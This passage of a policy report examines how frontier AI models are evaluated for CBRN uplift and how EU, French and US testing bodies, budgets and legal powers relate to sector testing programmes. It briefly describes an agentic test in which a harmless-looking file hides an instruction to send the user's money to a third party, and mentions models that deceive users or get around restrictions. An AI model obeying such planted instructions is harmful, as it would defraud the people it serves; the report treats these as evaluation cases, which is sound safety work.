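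Amazon has since run a much larger trial on a model it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. One group planned without the model and then revised its plans with it, a second had no access to it, and a third had it from the start. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed, and another expert stepped in when the scores were far apart.

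Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

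This is the best evidence so far that the method works in frontier assessment, because the result changed what a developer did before release. Experts rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work as expert-level instruction, depending on the field, but people's plans improved enough to count in only one of the four fields. A review of the model's answers would have missed that difference. The trial is limited because Amazon tested its own model and did not name it, and because nobody will ever check the experts' estimates of which plans would succeed.

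Other developers use similar methods that cannot measure uplift in this way. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists rate from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them develop attack scenarios. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, Anthropic reports no comparison group that attempted the task without it, and the developers in METR's trial were equally sure that AI had helped them when it had not.

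### When tests of the model alone mislead

These trials support the main argument for field testing, which is that we can't tell from a model's score what people will achieve with it. The score can overstate or understate their results. The models Bean and colleagues tested did far better alone than with users, but in some of the computer-based biology tasks, novices with models did better than the models alone. The meal planner in NIST's ARIA pilot also did worse in scripted testing than with ordinary users.

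An assessor therefore cannot apply a standard discount to test scores. A model that scores very well on a test may help novices very little, and a mediocre one may help a lot if its users can supply what it lacks or recognise its mistakes. The University of Virginia has received $3.4 million to study how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory capability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. If the relationship proved stable, assessors could run fewer trials.

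### What changes when the harm is severe

**Trial participants differ from real attackers.** A hospital can recruit the nurses who will use its product, but a frontier assessor must rely on paid volunteers. Active Site's participants worked four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group would work longer and might hire an expert. More effort would probably raise success rates both with and without a model, so it is hard to tell whether the trial understates or overstates the model's effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

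The results of a trial also depend on the participants' skill. Anthropic's testers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A trial with novices could thus underestimate how much the model would help a trained biologist. It could also overestimate that help, as METR's first trial with experienced developers suggests, because experts may already work faster than the AI can help them.

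Ethics and safety rule out a realistic test of a dangerous task, so researchers use a harmless substitute, as Active Site did, or stop at a written plan, as Amazon did. Neither approach tests a whole attack. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and a real attacker could fail at any of these steps. Sector testers face a milder version of this problem. Bean and colleagues used written cases to protect participants, but a hospital could later run supervised trials with real patients.

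Researchers cannot publish everything about these trials. Active Site's advisory board, which included specialists in biosecurity and national security, assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. When researchers have to withhold prompts, plans or scoring details, outsiders can't fully check the result or repeat the trial.

**The model may be out of date before the results appear.** Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. Active Site's study took about six months, and GPT-5 came out while its participants were still in the laboratory. A hospital can postpone an update until it has tested the new version, but an attacker can use the newest model available.

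**It is becoming harder to keep control groups from using AI.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Active Site largely prevented this by blocking AI on the devices it supplied, and only four people in its control group admitted to occasional use. Results are also harder to interpret if everyone already has access to a capable model, because a comparison with the internet without AI measures the effect of AI in general. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what that model would add.

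### Which practices frontier evaluators have reused

Ethics approval transfers well from medical trials to uplift trials. An independent review board approved Active Site's protocol, just as a university committee approved the medical trial. But such boards mainly protect participants, so an uplift trial also needs people who can judge whether the results might help an attacker, which was one of the advisory board's jobs.

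Preregistration is at least as useful for frontier work, especially when a developer tests its own product and would prefer to find no uplift. Active Site registered its design before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone learned which participants were in which group. It lowered one success threshold after the laboratory work ended but before the group assignments were known, and it disclosed the change.

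Blind annotation also works for both kinds of assessment, and Amazon's scoring resembles ARIA's. The annotators are harder to reuse, because someone trained to spot an unsuitable recipe cannot judge a plan for a chemical attack. Amazon needed specialists with doctorates or long experience in weapons, reactors or counter-terrorism.

Participant pools are useful mainly for short tasks that anyone can do. Bean and colleagues recruited volunteers through the online platform Prolific and paid them £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. A hospital's list of willing nurses would have been little help to Active Site, whose participants spent a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. It would also have been little help to Amazon, which invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 because each had to know a little about the relevant science but not too much.

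Frontier evaluators have adopted most of these practices, but they appear to have taken them from medicine and the social sciences rather than from AI testbeds or sandboxes. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also cites clinical standards. None of the trials here reports using a protocol, questionnaire or group of participants from a European testing facility or from ARIA. Active Site did use NIST's public source of random numbers to assign people to groups. NIST would be well placed to connect testbeds and frontier trials more directly, since it runs ARIA and is drafting guidance on evaluating uplift.

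## Staff, laboratories and access to models

Frontier evaluators might also be able to share staff and premises with sector programmes. If a hospital that tests a triage assistant could also help assess the underlying model, a government would not have to pay for all of the staff and premises twice.

### What a frontier evaluator needs

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluation team needs specialists in pathogens to write the tasks and judge the answers, engineers to draw out the model's best performance, and secure computers. It also needs access to the model before release, which a developer may grant voluntarily or because the law requires it. Everyone on the team has to keep dangerous answers and company secrets confidential.

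| Need | EU testing facilities | Sandbox authorities | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in dangerous fields | Mostly physicians, farm scientists and roboticists | Mostly lawyers and product regulators | Annotators trained on harmless scenarios |
| Elicitation engineers | Product testers with some relevant skills | None required | Red teamers who attack guardrails |
| Secure computing | Protected environments for patient data | Can use the testing facilities' equipment | A NIST test platform, with models kept by their developers |
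| Access before release | Whatever the seller has bought | Whatever the applicant brings | Applications that developers submit |
| Legal authority | None | Over AI systems, but not general-purpose models | None |
| Handling secrets | Patient data and trade secrets | Trade secrets and exit reports | Anonymous submissions |

The lack of specialists is probably the hardest gap to fill. An emergency physician can recognise and treat nerve agent poisoning, but usually can't tell whether a recipe for the agent would work.

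Elicitation is also a separate skill, as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* shows. Government AI institutes gave two openly available models a set of hacking tasks and varied the test conditions. The models had run into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken some of these failures for a lack of ability. One model also did worse when the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. A tester at an EU facility normally checks a product as the seller has configured it, and so has little reason to look for the settings at which the model is most capable.

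Secure computing is easier to reuse. A hospital's secure computing environment could store transcripts of a frontier test, particularly if evaluators access the model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. But hospitals design these environments to protect patients' privacy, and that level of protection is not enough for a model without safeguards.

### LNE in the EU facilities and in INESIA

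France is the clearest example of shared capacity. Its metrology laboratory, LNE, coordinates the French partners in the EU's health, farming and city networks. LNE is also one of four members of INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025. The other members are the computer science institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models and support regulation.

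At least one senior LNE employee has worked for both agrifoodTEF and INESIA. agrifoodTEF lists Agnes Delaborde as coordinator of its French node. SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), a short professional profile, lists her under both LNE and INESIA and describes her as manager of a team of 15 engineers and researchers. Her earlier projects covered agricultural, industrial and medical robots as well as language processing. More recently, agrifoodTEF's *French Node* gives another LNE employee, Rémi Regnier, as the contact, so Delaborde may have handed over the coordinator role.

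Delaborde also contributed to the part of the international exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that the testers gave two models everyday tasks and simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others a harmless-looking file contained an instruction to send the user's money to a third party. The French participants supplied 13 fraud tasks from the public benchmark AgentDojo, translated material, annotated results and tried variations of the test.

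This is evidence that the same people can work on both sector products and general-purpose models. It is weaker evidence about severe risks, because the French participants worked on ordinary fraud and data leaks, while colleagues from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests.

It is harder to show that the EU facilities and language model evaluations share methods. Some of LNE's work for the facilities' customers must help its staff evaluate a language model, since both jobs involve writing a test plan and defining a failure. But the tasks in the fraud and leakage tests came from seven public benchmarks and a set written in Kenya, and Seah and colleagues do not mention any test from an EU facility.

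LNE's expertise predates the EU facilities, which opened in 2023. By early 2025 the laboratory had worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations. In May 2024, LNE and Inria agreed to set up a joint AI evaluation programme. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* traces INESIA to agreements that Inria already had with the other three members. Inria also belongs to the French farming node, so two of INESIA's four members, LNE and Inria, also work in the EU facilities. The most likely explanation is that France had a small group of experienced AI evaluators and gave them both jobs.

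INESIA gets its experience with state secrets from the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister and leads the institute jointly with a directorate of the economy ministry. An experimental farm has no comparable source of this experience.

### What became of ARIA's link to the US AI Safety Institute

NIST (2024) announced on 9 May 2024 that ARIA "will inform the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The institute's consortium of outside organisations might also help run ARIA-style tests on a larger scale. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department reorganised the institute as CAISI.

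It is unclear whether ARIA has informed CAISI's work since then. In January 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models. In its announcement, NIST says the guidance draws on CAISI's evaluations of frontier models with leading US companies and on measurement research "at NIST and beyond". That research could include ARIA, but the announcement does not mention it. ARIA's field testing would also have had little to contribute to guidance on automated tests.

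NIST does not appear to have publicised a CAISI evaluation that used ARIA's data, scoring method or testers. CAISI does not publish all of its work on national security, and the two groups belong to the same institute, so staff may have exchanged ideas informally. Still, the public evidence for this transfer is mainly a 2024 statement of intent.

### US government access to unreleased models

ARIA could not have given CAISI access to unreleased models. NIST explained in 2024 that it tests only technology that owners submit. CAISI has relied instead on agreements with developers and signed new ones in May 2026, according to Underside's *CAISI (NIST): new testing agreements to harden sovereign AI* (2026).

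The government has since gained more control over model releases than its formal policy provides. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

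Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the government even though the framework is formally voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The EU's separate route for models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it if the information the Office has requested is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

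The Office can begin an evaluation with a structured dialogue, asking the developer about its tests and safeguards. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Office must give reasons and a deadline, and a developer that refuses can be fined. The Office may do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. Afterwards, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability.

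This goes far beyond anything available to a testing facility. If the developer of the model in the triage assistant refuses to discuss a worrying answer, the hospital can do little except stop using the assistant.

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) lists on-site inspections, binding commitments from providers, fines and periodic penalty payments. In a recital, the European Union also calls on the Commission to provide adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but gives no number.

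**Testing for national authorities.** *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test AI at the request of public authorities and give independent technical advice. Unlike with the sector facilities, the authority chooses what to test, and the product may already be on sale. A market surveillance authority that received complaints about the triage assistant could ask such a structure to test it without waiting for the seller to volunteer.

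The structures are still at an early stage. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* describes a €1.5 million pilot whose organisers must produce test procedures, training material and recommendations for a permanent service. France coordinates the pilot, called TestAI, which is meant to check AI systems against the Act, not to look for dangerous capabilities in models. But the Commission can also ask the structures for advice, and Article 84 does not limit that advice to products.

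**Contracts for safety evaluations.** The AI Office buys much of its specialist help. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the Office needs contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. Four of the six lots cover the risks that companies must always consider under the Code of Practice, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks such as damage to democratic processes. The contractors hold workshops to model the risks, suggest thresholds and build new tests, which the European Commission keeps private.

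The winners announced so far come mainly from research and consulting. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) names two other members, SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The consortium's subcontractors include specialists in weapons threats and building evaluations. For the sociotechnical lot, Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists partners such as the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and experts from Leiden and Oxford. Neither list includes a hospital, an experimental farm or a factory.

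**A European evaluation centre.** The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission therefore plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity must cover cybersecurity and should build on member states' expertise, so INESIA's members could take part. The Commission will also propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice.

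The same plan includes a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test AI for cyber defence. Participants will need their own access to the models and will choose their own test methods. The Commission explicitly separates this work from the evaluation of systemic risk. For example, an electricity company will use the platform to test whether a model can find faults in its software. Evaluators at the new centre will test whether the model could help someone attack the grid.

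This division makes sense for most tasks because the users and confidentiality requirements differ, but it could be wasteful where the equipment is the same. For example, the platform will reuse "cyber ranges", simulated networks where people can practise attack and defence safely, and frontier evaluators need such networks too.

### How the budgets compare

The sums for the two kinds of work are very different:

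| Programme | Budget | Period or status |
|---|---|---|
| The four EU sector networks | Over €220 million | Five years |
| AI Office contracts for safety evaluations | €9.08 million | About three years |
| TestAI | €1.5 million | Pilot |
| French state funding for the four networks | €7.4 million | €5.8 million paid by 30 June 2025 |
| French state funding for INESIA | €36 million | Nothing committed by 30 June 2025 |

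The figure for the contracts comes from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong forum post urging safety organisations to apply. It lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the same for loss of control, and €2 million for cyberattacks.

The EU spends about seven times as much per year on the sector networks as on the contracts, at about €22 million compared with roughly €3 million. The networks' total funding is about 24 times the contracts' total because half of the networks' money comes from other sources and their grants last longer. The contract figures also exclude the salaries of the AI Office's own evaluators.

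France planned to spend much more on INESIA than on the sector networks. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the French court of audit (Cour des comptes), found that by the end of June 2025 the state had paid most of its contribution to the networks but had not yet chosen the body that would manage INESIA's €36 million. The institute has no legal personality, which may have complicated the process. These figures are more than a year old, so payments to INESIA may have started since.

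### Whether sector programmes train evaluators or compete for them

Supporters of sector programmes can argue that these programmes train people whom frontier evaluators may later need. LNE sells training in AI evaluation as one of its subsidised services, and TestAI's organisers have to teach staff from national authorities and the Commission. LOBA's *EUSAiR project* describes similar aims for the EU's sandbox pilots. Someone who has spent two years testing medical software has learned to write a protocol, handle sensitive data and tell a company that its product has failed. These skills are useful in a frontier evaluation, though the person would still have to learn elicitation.

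Trust is a less convincing benefit. Futurium reports that the EUSAiR pilots brought together companies, regulators and testing sites. A company that has had a good experience with a regulator may be more open with it later. But most customers of the EU facilities are small firms that build products, and their trust does little to persuade a frontier developer to hand over an unreleased model.

Several testing programmes may be relying on the same few people. LNE's team of 15 would be small even for one of the laboratory's three EU networks. SecureBio won its contract with the AI Office after an earlier one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU and the US now both depend partly on the same biosecurity specialists. This may mean that SecureBio is good at the work, but it also suggests that there are few alternatives.

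The two kinds of work also compete for money, at least in principle. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* notes that the contracts are funded by the Digital Europe programme, which also pays the EU's half of the cost of the sector networks. Moving 5% of the roughly €110 million planned for the networks to safety evaluations would have increased the evaluations' funding by €5.5 million, or about 60%.

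For most staff, though, the competition is weak. If the EU closed a test farm, it would save money but gain no experts on pathogens, and the agronomists would probably stay in farming. The two fields compete mainly for general AI evaluators, such as LNE's, who can do either job. A government with few such people should give them protected time for frontier work and let sector programmes train their successors. Training evaluators justifies a modest link between the two fields, but funding a testing facility whose products nobody needed would be an expensive way to do it.

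### Cheap changes that would make sector tests more useful

Sector programmes could help frontier evaluators more without hiring any weapons specialists. The simplest change is to record exactly which model was tested. For the triage assistant, the test report should give the model's name and version, the test dates, the seller's instructions to the model, its settings and tools, and any filters on its output. A competent seller already has this information, so adding it might take an hour. The Commission could require these details in sandbox exit reports through the implementing regulation, which is still a draft.

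Testers should also keep logs. In the international exercise, evaluators read transcripts to separate a model's mistakes from faults in the test computers, and found that unsafe reasoning could appear even when the outcome was harmless. A hospital that records only "wrong category" cannot check for either problem. It could save the full input, intermediate steps and output for each serious failure, remove the patient's details and store the record in its protected environment. It doesn't need to keep every conversation forever.

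Publishing failures would be harder, because companies pay for confidential tests and could stay away. Governments have some leverage because they subsidise the tests. A facility could offer the largest discount to companies that allow it to publish an anonymous account of serious failures six months after the test, which would give the companies time to fix them. There is a precedent in ARIA, where NIST told participants in 2024 that they could remain anonymous but that the public would still see the results for every technology tested. Facilities should not publish a failure if doing so would show people how to get dangerous help from a model.

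Such failures need a private reporting line to frontier evaluators, which would naturally be the AI Office in the EU and CAISI in the US. Article 89 of the AI Act already provides part of a European route by allowing companies that build on a general-purpose model to complain to the AI Office about its developer. But the seller of the triage assistant would have to allege a breach of the Act, and it may not want to accuse the supplier its product depends on. A hospital or testing facility should be able to report worrying behaviour without alleging a breach.

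The reporting line to the AI Office would need a filter, since the Office's evaluation unit is small. Errors such as a wrong triage category should go to the seller. Testers could report to the Office when a failure still occurs without the seller's software, or when the model gives dangerous help, gets around a restriction or deceives its users. They should inform the model's developer at the same time, unless the Office asks them to wait. Even a few reports a year might be worthwhile if one of them described a behaviour that no evaluator had thought to test for.
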